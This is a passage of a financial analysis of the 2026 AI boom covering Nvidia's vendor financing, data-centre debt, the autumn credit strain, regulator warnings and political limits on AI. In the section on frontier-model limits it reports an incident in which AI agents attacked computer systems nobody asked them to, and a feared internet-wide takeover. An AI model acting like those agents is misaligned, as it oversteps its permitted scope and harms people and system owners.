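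When a company's stakes in other companies gain value, the gains can add to its profit. In the July quarter, Nvidia reported profit of $2.46 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.22 on its adjusted measure. The difference probably came from gains on shares it owned. Phillips used the adjusted figures, so the P/Es of 34 and 15 leave out most such gains.

Nvidia also guarantees revenue for neoclouds. A lender may refuse to finance a data centre that has no long-term tenant, so Nvidia promises to pay for part of the computing if nobody else rents it. This assures the lender of some income, so the neocloud can borrow to buy Nvidia's chips. In return, Nvidia receives a share of any rent above the guaranteed minimum. Kress described this as getting paid twice. But if demand collapsed, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and also have to pay for computing that nobody wanted.

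Nvidia's customers are also taking longer to pay. The average time rose from 45 days to 60 in the July quarter, which amounts to about $16 billion of extra credit. Tunguz thinks Nvidia did this to help buyers who need financing. Kress said the longer terms were for large orders from customers with good credit ratings, which would make them much less worrying.

Huang's defence is that if one AI developer can't pay, Nvidia can supply the computing to another, so he thinks "the risk is low". That is convincing if a single developer fails while demand stays strong, but much less so if many run short of money at once, because there would be no obvious customer for the spare chips.

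Kress expected the AI developers that Nvidia supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Even if sales stayed at the latest quarter's rate, that share would be about $116 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning from their customers in July. Most of Nvidia's sales would still go to buyers who can pay without its help, so circular financing can't explain the whole boom, but it is too large to ignore when judging the P/E.

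The accounting inquiry into Nvidia makes these arrangements harder to judge. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is at an early stage of the inquiry and may bring no charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. News organisations had not established exactly what the Commission was examining. If the inquiry led Nvidia to restate its profits, every P/E based on them would change.

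Lucent, an American maker of telecom equipment, shows how supplier financing can go wrong. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, around a quarter of its yearly revenue. Many of those customers went bankrupt when the dot-com boom ended, and Lucent lost the money and the sales. Nvidia's guarantees of up to $108.5 billion are also about a quarter of its yearly revenue at the latest rate. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent ever was, and could cover the full amount with less than six months of its current profit. But it would have to pay during a slump, when its profit would be much smaller.

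## Whether the boom can go on being financed

Novogratz told investors in Greenwich that rising borrowing costs would slow the AI rally but not stop it. That is probably true of the hyperscalers, which could pay much more interest without much harm to their profits. It is less true of the neoclouds and developers that build data centres mostly with borrowed money. By October 2026 some of them faced interest of 11% to 15% a year, and others had shelved plans to sell shares. A company that can't finance a data centre doesn't order chips for it, so these financing problems also affect the shares that Novogratz recommended.

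### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with the cash they earned from advertising, software and cloud services. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the five largest will spend $780 billion on data centres this year, almost five times as much as in 2023. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan Asset Management said their spare cash "kind of ran out".

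They have made up the difference mainly with corporate bonds, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Microsoft and Alphabet can issue bonds at interest rates only slightly above the American government's. In July Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that the top five would issue $175 billion of bonds in 2026. By November the Bank of England expected more than $305 billion, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two figures may cover slightly different companies, but borrowing has evidently grown faster than many people expected.

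Neoclouds have less cash and weaker credit, so they usually have to offer lenders security, such as the chips and customers' contracts to rent them, which the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. Developers also bundle the rents from finished data centres into bonds. FXStreet's *Why credit markets aren’t pricing $570B of AI debt* (2026) says that sales of such bonds rose from about $4 billion a year before 2023 to $27 billion in 2025. Investment firms such as Blackstone and Apollo make many of the private loans. In August, Nvidia announced plans with six firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time.

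A company can also sell new shares. It never has to repay that money, but its existing owners end up with a smaller part of it. Alphabet announced an $85 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. SpaceX's IPO eventually raised $86 billion, probably because its banks used their usual right to sell 15% more than the original $75 billion.

Debt now pays for about a third of AI capital expenditure, and the hyperscalers account for about 40% of that debt. If both estimates are right, borrowing by neoclouds, developers and single-project companies pays for roughly a fifth of the spending.

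### One data centre, from loan to repayment

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a large project is financed, as described in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. Beignet, a company set up to borrow for the project, raised about $27 billion in debt, around 90% of the project's value, so the owners had to put in only about $3 billion.

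That money pays for construction. Meta then rents the campus, and the rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that the project would have $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owed its lenders. The leases can run to 2049, but Meta can end them every four years. If it does, the owners will sell the property, and Meta must cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. So the lenders are relying heavily on Meta's promise as well as on the buildings.

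A neocloud's project is smaller and usually riskier. Suppose that a neocloud spends $1.25 billion on a data centre full of chips. It puts in $250 million and borrows $1 billion, which it will repay in equal instalments over five years. A customer pays $400 million a year for the computing, and electricity, staff and other running costs come to $120 million. That leaves $280 million a year for the lender. The yearly instalment is

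loan × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years. At 7% the instalment is $244 million, and the neocloud keeps $36 million. At 15% it is $298 million, and the neocloud is $18 million short every year, although the chips and the customer are exactly the same. The highest rate at which this project can pay its lender is about 12.4%.

Even if it borrows at 7%, the neocloud gets back only $180 million of its $250 million in the first five years, so it needs the chips to keep earning money after that. At 15%, it would have to raise its price by about 14% to keep its $36 million a year. A customer might accept that while computing is scarce, but a rival that had borrowed at 7% could offer the old price and still make money.

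Interest matters much more when a loan takes decades to repay, as loans on buildings often do. For each $1 billion borrowed, the yearly payments are:

| | Five-year loan on chips | 24-year loan on a building |
|---|---|---|
| At 7% | $244 million | $87 million |
| At 15% | $298 million | $155 million |
| Increase | 22% | 78% |

If a developer planned a 24-year loan at 7% and, like Hyperion, expected $1.12 of cash for every $1 due, the rent would no longer cover the payments once the rate passed about 8.3%. This fits October remarks by Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist. She said yields on the highest-rated data centre bonds had risen from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7%, and she thought developers would find it much harder to issue the bonds at close to 8%. Her remarks appear in *AI债务融资激增* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 金融界.

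Higher rates don't usually change what a company pays on loans it already has. Rike and Buchanan say CoreWeave pays 7% on about 96% of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings. The 15% is the yield on its ordinary bonds, which aren't backed by specific chips or contracts. For example, a five-year bond that pays $9 a year yields 15% if its price falls from $100 to about $80. CoreWeave still pays $9 a year on that bond, but it would have to offer new lenders close to 15%.

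An existing project can still fall short on its loan payments if the customer's contract ends before the loan does. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to Schmedders. In the example above, a neocloud that borrowed at 7% would still owe $441 million after three years. If its customer left then, and newer chips had pushed rents down by 30%, it would have $160 million a year left after running costs to cover loan payments of $244 million.

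CoreWeave has a similar mismatch with its buildings. It signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out computing power for shorter periods, as Parekh notes, citing the New York Times. Some investors compare it to WeWork, an office company that took long leases, rented out desks for short periods and went bankrupt in 2023. CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

### The credit strain of autumn 2026

Signs of trouble were only mild in the summer. In July Amazon had to offer about 0.2 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds, as investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on sale, down from 3.2 times in March. As late as August, FXStreet wrote that no part of the credit market was treating AI debt as a credit risk.

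On 24 September news came out that Oracle had sent a *force majeure* notice to the developer of a large data centre in New Mexico, reserving the right to delay its lease payments because of events outside its control. About 20 banks had lent some $18 billion to the project, partly because of Oracle's lease. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and the notice did not cancel the lease. But Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*).

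The cost of insuring Oracle's debt also rose, and in late October it reached a record, as did the cost for SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta, 金融界 reported. Lenders buy this insurance through a *credit default swap*, a contract under which the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if the borrower defaults.

Global AI-related debt issuance had already fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Most of September had passed before Oracle's notice became known, so the notice can't explain much of the drop.

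June's unusually high total makes the fall look steeper. It probably included $25 billion of bonds that SpaceX sold days after its IPO. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of new AI bonds and loans in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 average was about $54 billion a month. September's total was less than half of that, even though September is usually a busy month for bond sales, so the slowdown was real.

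CoreWeave was hit hardest in October. Yields on some of its bonds passed 15%, and on 15 October Bloomberg reported that the price of insuring its debt implied odds of more than 60% that it would default within five years. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, those odds correspond to a fee of roughly $11 a year for every $100 of debt. The odds probably overstate the danger, since sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational, but the company has $72 billion of liabilities, and Microsoft provided about two thirds of its revenue in 2025.

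By the end of October, other borrowers were under strain too. 金融界 reported that at least 18 data centre financings in the riskier parts of the bond and loan markets yielded 10% or more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer more than 11% to find investors for a $5 billion loan to Volta, another neocloud. More than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data centre deals agreed that raising money had become much harder within a few months.

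Part of the reason was that some contracts let parties walk away from delayed projects. One hedge fund had turned down a deal because another party could leave if the project was more than three months late. A lawyer had seen contracts that let the customer leave after a delay of 180 days. Anthropic can abandon its $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a British neocloud, if a project in West Virginia is delayed. Lenders had treated such agreements as almost certain income, and after Oracle's notice they had good reason to read the exit clauses.

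Many lenders had also lent as much as they wanted to. Banks often pass on part of the risk of a large loan to insurers or investors, which lets them lend again. An executive at a large European bank said passing on the risk could now take five months, and some insurers said they were at or near their limit for data centres. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

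This reflected doubt about whether customers would pay enough. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it by then. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of its money after 2030. But a lender who wants repayment within five years can't wait for those earnings. Gartner also expects more than 80% of neoclouds to have closed or lost their independence by 2030.

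The evidence on demand was mixed. Weber, Sriram and Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders*, noted that spending on AI tokens had levelled off among customers of Ramp, a business payments company. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and it took in more cash than it spent. Customers were clearly spending money on AI, but it was not necessarily going to the companies that most needed to borrow.

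### How much higher rates hurt

Novogratz's claim holds up best for the strongest borrowers. The average yield on technology companies' investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose by about 1.4 percentage points in a year, to around 6%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 1.2 points over roughly the same period, so nearly all of the increase came from higher interest rates in general rather than worries about AI.

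The hyperscalers can afford the higher interest. An extra 1.4 percentage points on $305 billion of bonds costs $4.3 billion a year, just over 1% of the profit that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made in 2025. If they borrowed that much every year for five years, the extra cost would reach about $21 billion a year. That would be a nuisance, but hardly enough to make them stop investing in AI when each is afraid of falling behind the others.

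CoreWeave's bonds, by contrast, yielded around ten percentage points more than government bonds. Most of that gap reflected investors' doubts about CoreWeave, and it would have remained large even if the Federal Reserve had cut rates. Rike and Buchanan found that neoclouds with good tenants could still borrow at 7% to 9%, while those with uncertain customers had to pay about 15%.

The hyperscalers may reach a limit on how much they can borrow before borrowing becomes too expensive. A bond fund that keeps no more than 3% of its money in any one company has to stop buying a company's bonds when it reaches that limit, however safe they are. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, thought the difficulty would be finding buyers willing to take on more risk tied to the same few companies. Hyperscalers' leases and guarantees also support many of the neoclouds' loans, so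 an investor who buys both hyperscaler and neocloud debt may be less diversified than it seems. Citadel Securities was not predicting an imminent credit crunch, and technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone.

### Novogratz's reply

On Galaxy's third-quarter results call on 27 October, Novogratz said that the credit markets had indigestion and that investors' anxiety might be close to its peak. He saw no easy way out but expected things to improve with time. 东方财富网's *AI融资焦虑或近顶峰 亿万富豪Novogratz预计信贷市场将趋稳* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, says he took comfort from a share sale by Meta and from Anthropic's planned IPO, because he thought it would help the credit market if companies raised more from shareholders and less from lenders. Galaxy had an interest in the credit market improving because its data centres also depend on outside financing.

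His reasoning is sound but incomplete. Meta planned to issue $95 billion of new shares, about four times as much as all AI borrowers raised from lenders in September. If Meta had borrowed that sum at 6%, it would owe $5.7 billion a year in interest, and bond investors would have had to buy another $95 billion of its debt. Raising the money from shareholders instead leaves lenders with more to lend to other borrowers.

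But Meta was never in trouble as a borrower, and the neoclouds, which needed new shareholders more, were struggling to find them. Firmus, which is backed by Nvidia, shelved an IPO that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, a data centre developer that needs $174 billion of capital, put its IPO on hold. Lenders able to lend more after Meta's share sale might still prefer not to lend to Firmus or SB Energy.

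Companies can sell more shares and still take on more debt. SpaceX went to the bond market within days of its IPO, and by the time of Galaxy's call it was borrowing another $40 billion to buy AI chips, according to a headline on 东方财富网. Selling shares gives a company a bigger cushion against losses, which can make lenders willing to lend it more.

Later events mostly went against Novogratz. The day after the call, Bloomberg reported that the bond manager Pimco had sold about half of two large AI holdings, $18 billion of debt for a Meta data centre and $10 billion for an Oracle one. Schmedders wrote on 3 December that huge new debt sales had then pushed bond prices down. Yields therefore rose, and investors' anxiety had probably not peaked by 27 October. Companies still sold all that debt, which they could not have done if lenders had stopped lending. Novogratz was therefore right that the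 market could keep working, though he was too early about the price of credit.

Anthropic had published its IPO prospectus by late October, and on 23 November Morningstar valued its shares at $92 each. 东方财富网 billed the IPO as the largest in history, which would mean raising more than SpaceX's $86 billion. But even $90 billion would cover only about an eighth of the $750 billion that Anthropic might spend on computing over the next few years. The rest would have to come from customers, lenders or later share sales.

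Novogratz's remedy is also in tension with his advice to buy AI-linked shares. In May he suggested that a flood of IPOs might mark the top of the market, and Dalio counts heavy share sales among the things that burst bubbles. Selling shares to protect lenders makes defaults less likely, but it doesn't help shareholders who bought in early October.

### What the central banks and the IMF said

The Federal Reserve published its *Financial Stability Report* on 13 November. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds issued by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed's figure is well above Goldman's partly because it includes another month, and the two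 probably count different kinds of debt.

The Fed also asked market participants what worried them. In September and October, 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring, according to now 財經's *聯儲局調查* (2026). Their concerns included cyberattacks as well as financing, so not all of the 87% necessarily expected a debt crisis. The survey ended before the turmoil at Nvidia in November.

More reassuringly, the Fed found that banks had plenty of capital and that the extra yield investment-grade companies paid over the government had hardly changed. The Fed also saw a possible benefit in circular financing. If a small data centre operator failed, the large companies that had guaranteed its debts could absorb the loss before it reached the banks. But those companies could lose far more than their published debts suggest.

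The Bank of England was somewhat more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to another. The Bank put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases on unfinished data centres, at more than $4 trillion. The Fed's comparable figure was about $3 trillion, and the difference lends some support to the Bank's point about opacity.

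Schmedders describes one way trouble could spread. After the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, it also gave one to the debt behind Hyperion and behind another Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, so an investor who held all three was exposed to the same risk in each. Some of the money lent comes from ordinary savers. CDPQ, which manages pensions in Quebec, joined a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, and a Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August.

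Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, had warned of another weakness at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal mid-year. He was most worried that both the borrowers and the investors were using borrowed money, ChannelNews reported. A fund that has borrowed to buy data centre bonds may have to sell when their price falls, as in Dalio's account of a crash, even if every payment on the bonds has arrived on time. The Fed found in November that hedge funds' borrowing was the highest since records began in 2013.

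In April, the IMF thought that a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on financial stability overall, though it could hurt companies that relied on circular financing, according to The New Arab. Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and other firms had already limited withdrawals from some of their private lending funds. By the autumn, Vamvakidis and Wu were listing AI, bond yields and cyberattacks among the rising risks to global markets.

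None of these institutions predicted a crash. The Bank of England noted that Britain's financial system had coped well with the autumn's losses, which had done little damage in other markets. But it also suggested that the AI boom might be pushing up interest rates around the world, because the builders compete with governments, households and other companies for the same savings. If so, the rising borrowing costs that Novogratz described as a headwind for the rally are partly a result of the boom, and may rise further the longer it lasts.

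## Whether governments or AI companies will slow the boom

A shortage of money could slow the boom, and governments or AI companies could also slow it on purpose. Novogratz told investors in Greenwich that a deliberate slowdown was unlikely because both main American parties see the race with China as existential. Whether he is right depends on the kind of limit. Limits on the most advanced AI models, data centre construction and chip exports would each hurt different companies, and rivalry with China makes some of these limits less likely and others more likely.

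### Why neither country stops alone

The reasoning behind Novogratz's claim resembles the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that America and China each choose whether to race or slow down, and that the results are worth the following amounts, with America's first:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

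If China slows down, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for America either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down.

President Trump reasons similarly. When a reporter asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, wanted some safety measures but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Neither the American nor the Chinese government trusts the idea of a slowdown. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called it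 an American strategy to contain China.

But racing against a slower rival might be worth only 2, because an AI system that nobody can control would harm the winner too. America would then do better by slowing down, as long as it could be sure that China was doing the same. Something like this happened in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each thought the other threatened its survival, but each could count the other's silos by satellite. Checking what happens inside a data centre is much harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute as saying that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present.

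A country that is ahead can also slow down somewhat without any agreement. If American companies lead by eight months and then make nine months' progress a year while Chinese companies make twelve, the lead lasts two years and eight months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Rivalry with China therefore makes a long halt unlikely, but it leaves room for a slowdown that covers the whole time many people will hold their shares.

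### Federal policy so far

Most of what Washington has done supports Novogratz's advice. On 29 September, a week before the Greenwich forum, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on outside evaluators and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). He backed more data centres at the same time, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Hiring outside evaluators will cost the companies little compared with what they spend on computing.

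The accord may not stay voluntary. It refers to possible future laws, and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Trump had also hesitated over an executive order on AI in the spring. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how he postponed a signing ceremony in May, then signed an order on 2 June. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but doesn't require them to get a licence.

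The toughest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems far more capable than people. Even after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to become law.

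Novogratz's remark about both parties is only partly right, because they agree more about China than about what AI companies should be free to do at home. President Biden's administration introduced broad controls on AI chip exports to China in 2022, so leading Democrats take the rivalry seriously. But Barack Obama urged Democrats in September to campaign on AI safety and job losses, and some of them, like Sanders, wanted to go much further.

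A disaster could change this quickly. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident, which implies that it could follow one. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019, even though this helped Boeing's European rival, Airbus. America's rivalry with China is more serious than Boeing's with Airbus, but the kind of accident that worries AI researchers is also more serious than two plane crashes.

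### Limits on the most advanced models

On 12 September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Amodei did so first, in an essay, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

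Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither man proposed stopping AI development, and Altman expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be because safety work has significant costs.

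Such a slowdown might not hurt chipmakers much. Suppose AI developers use $100 billion of computing a year, $40 billion of it to develop new models and the rest to serve customers. If they cut development by a quarter, they would need 10% less computing. Extra safety testing would use some of the freed computing, and customers would still want the existing models.

AI developers might even make more money from a slowdown. If a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a better one replaces it, the developer loses $2 billion if it is replaced after eight months but makes $4 billion if it is replaced after 14. The model would last longer only if competitors slowed down too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies write the rules under an exemption from competition law. A slowdown arranged that way could benefit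 their shareholders.

Slower progress could still hurt share prices by disappointing investors. Novogratz thinks people are drawn to a machine that never stops learning, and one that learns on a schedule agreed with evaluators is less exciting to invest in.

The companies' behaviour after 12 September gave investors little reason to expect a sharp slowdown. OpenAI postponed its IPO, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. But on 29 September it launched products meant to let AI work more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO plans and, Reuters reported, was preparing to warn buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their call was a bid for favourable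 regulation or an election tactic.

The government had already shown it could hold back an American AI company. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that required no licence, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

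This is strong evidence against the idea that Washington will never restrain its own companies, but the financial damage was small. At its late-May rate, Anthropic's entire revenue for those 19 days would have been about $2.4 billion. Customers could still pay for its older models, and its revenue kept growing quickly that summer.

### Limits on building data centres

Novogratz's argument is weakest on data centres, because people who live near them have little reason to consider competition with China. If a new data centre helps America stay ahead, the whole country benefits, but local residents bear most of the noise and the demand for water and land. A county council can therefore reject a project even if every member wants America to stay ahead.

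Electricity customers also bear some of the cost. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of those payments for 2025–26 to data centres. That is about $140 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a research project by the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The combined figure for roughly the next three months was $98 billion. Heatmap, an energy news site, counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

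These numbers are small next to the industry's plans. The cancelled projects on Heatmap's list would have used about 4.7 gigawatts, less than 1% of the 527 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh counted in developers' plans. If cancellations quadrupled again, they would reach about 3.6%. Some of these projects would never have secured funding or power, and developers can often move a rejected project to a county with less opposition.

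Delays are probably the bigger danger. A lawsuit by neighbours can easily last 180 days, and some contracts let the tenant leave after a delay that long. The lender then loses the income it was relying on. Local opposition is therefore most dangerous when credit is already tight, as it was in autumn 2026.

Trump still supported data centres in September, but candidates from both parties were distancing themselves from them, ABC News reported. In November, after a sharp fall in AI-linked shares, Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow construction. They were also worried about financing and returns, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the election. Congress has less control than states and counties over where data centres go, and the result may have mattered more as a sign of what voters think.

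A modest slowdown in building would have effects well beyond the developers. If local opposition delayed a tenth of the five largest buyers' planned 2027 spending until later years, their spending would grow by 46% in 2027 instead of the 63% that Nvidia's forecast implies. Nvidia would still grow fast, but the profit forecasts that made its shares look cheap in October would be too high.

Companies that already own data centres could gain from a slowdown, because computing would stay scarce. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, warned on 21 October that computing was already too expensive and that building more slowly would keep it so, adding to inflation and endangering the economy, according to 澎湃新闻. BlackRock is hardly neutral, since it belongs to a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. But his point about prices is sound, so an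 investor worried about local opposition might prefer a company with finished data centres to one with only sites and plans.

### Limits on chip exports

Rivalry with China makes limits on chip exports more likely, since these limits are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese developers. An investor who buys Nvidia because of that rivalry therefore also risks the US government banning some of its sales.

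An export restriction can cost a chipmaker billions of dollars in one quarter. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and its shares fell about 7% the next day. It then estimated that the restriction would cost it $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter.

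Nvidia's total revenue nevertheless rose in that quarter, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, because demand elsewhere made up for the lack of H20 sales in China. By the summer of 2026 its quarterly revenue had doubled, so losing another $8 billion would have cost it about 8% of sales. Limits on exports to China are unlikely to end the boom by themselves while other customers are waiting for chips. They would hurt more after demand had weakened, because Nvidia would have fewer other buyers to replace the lost sales.

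American policy has also moved in the other direction. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A president can cite competition with China as a reason to sell chips or to withhold them, so the rivalry is little help in predicting the next rule.

China can also impose limits. In October 2025 it announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chip factories need in small amounts, but suspended the controls within weeks. A conflict over Taiwan is a more serious danger, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Nvidia could not quickly replace those factories, so in the worst case the rivalry that Novogratz finds reassuring would stop the boom.

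### How much the investment case depends on politics

Novogratz only needs to be right that no government will cause a crash soon. In the earlier example, buying AI-linked shares beats holding a government bond if the chance of a crash is below about 17.5% a quarter, and the betting odds in May implied about 10%. If politics added three percentage points to that, the expected return would fall from 5% a quarter to 3.5%, still better than the bond. Politics would have to add more than seven points to make the bond the better choice, and nothing Washington had done by early December suggests a risk that large.

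But the claim doesn't give much support to the case for investing either. A government that wants to win a race will encourage companies to build, but that doesn't make customers pay for what the companies build. The American government badly wanted railways in the 1860s and gave the builders huge areas of land, but many of the railways still went bankrupt after 1873. Rivalry also doesn't guarantee that spending will last. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the Moon landing, and had fallen by more than half after inflation by 1974, while the Soviet Union was still a rival.

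Novogratz is therefore probably right that Washington won't deliberately halt AI development unless there is a disaster. That is a good answer to investors who avoid AI-linked shares for fear of a federal ban, but a much weaker one to those who fear that lenders will pull back, customers won't pay enough or a county council will reject a project.

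## Whether investors can buy into a bubble and leave in time

Even if lenders and governments let the boom continue, investors who follow Novogratz's advice have to sell before most of the eventual fall. The end of a bubble is harder to see coming than he suggests when he says bubbles "end spectacularly". Most crashes arrive suddenly after a burst of excess, but the excess is much easier to recognise afterwards. Some skilled investors have made money from bubbles they recognised at the time, but not everyone in a bubble can sell before the price falls.

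### Symbolic events and market peaks

In May Novogratz named two events that had marked the end of earlier bubbles and one that might mark the end of this one. All three happened within a few months of a market peak:

| Event | Date | Market peak |
|---|---|---|
| AOL and Time Warner announce their merger | 10 January 2000 | Nasdaq, 10 March 2000 |
| Britain hands over Hong Kong | 1 July 1997 | Hong Kong, 7 August 1997; Thailand, January 1994 |
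| SpaceX's IPO | June 2026 | Nvidia's highest price so far, 6 October 2026 |

The AOL merger is his best example, but an investor had to treat the announcement as the signal to sell. By the time the companies completed the deal in January 2001, the Nasdaq had already lost about half its value.

Hong Kong shares rose another 10% in the five weeks after the handover, then lost 60% within about a year. Selling at the handover would have been too late for investors in Thailand, where the Asian crisis began. Thai shares had peaked more than three years earlier and had already fallen about 70%.

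Other events that look just as symbolic did not mark the end of a boom. Facebook's IPO in May 2012 was the largest by a technology company at the time. Its shares halved within four months, but the Nasdaq more than quintupled by late 2021. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, went public in 2014 in what was then the largest IPO in history, and the S&P 500 rose about 60% by the end of 2019. Bitcoin hit a record near $65,000 the day the crypto exchange Coinbase went public in April 2021. Bitcoin's price halved by July, then set a higher record in November.

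Some bubbles have no symbol. American house prices peaked in 2006 without any spectacular event, and the bank Lehman Brothers failed spectacularly more than two years later. "Spectacular" can describe the excess before a peak or the collapse after it, but only the excess can help investors sell in time.

### How often booms crash

Famous crashes are a misleading guide because people forget the booms that carried on. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, 21 of which ended in a crash, which they defined as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

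Crashes were more common after larger gains:

| Minimum gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Number of cases | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

The chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period was 14%. The 40 cases aren't independent, though, because the 21 crashes come from about eight periods, and five of the crashes are from the dot-com years.

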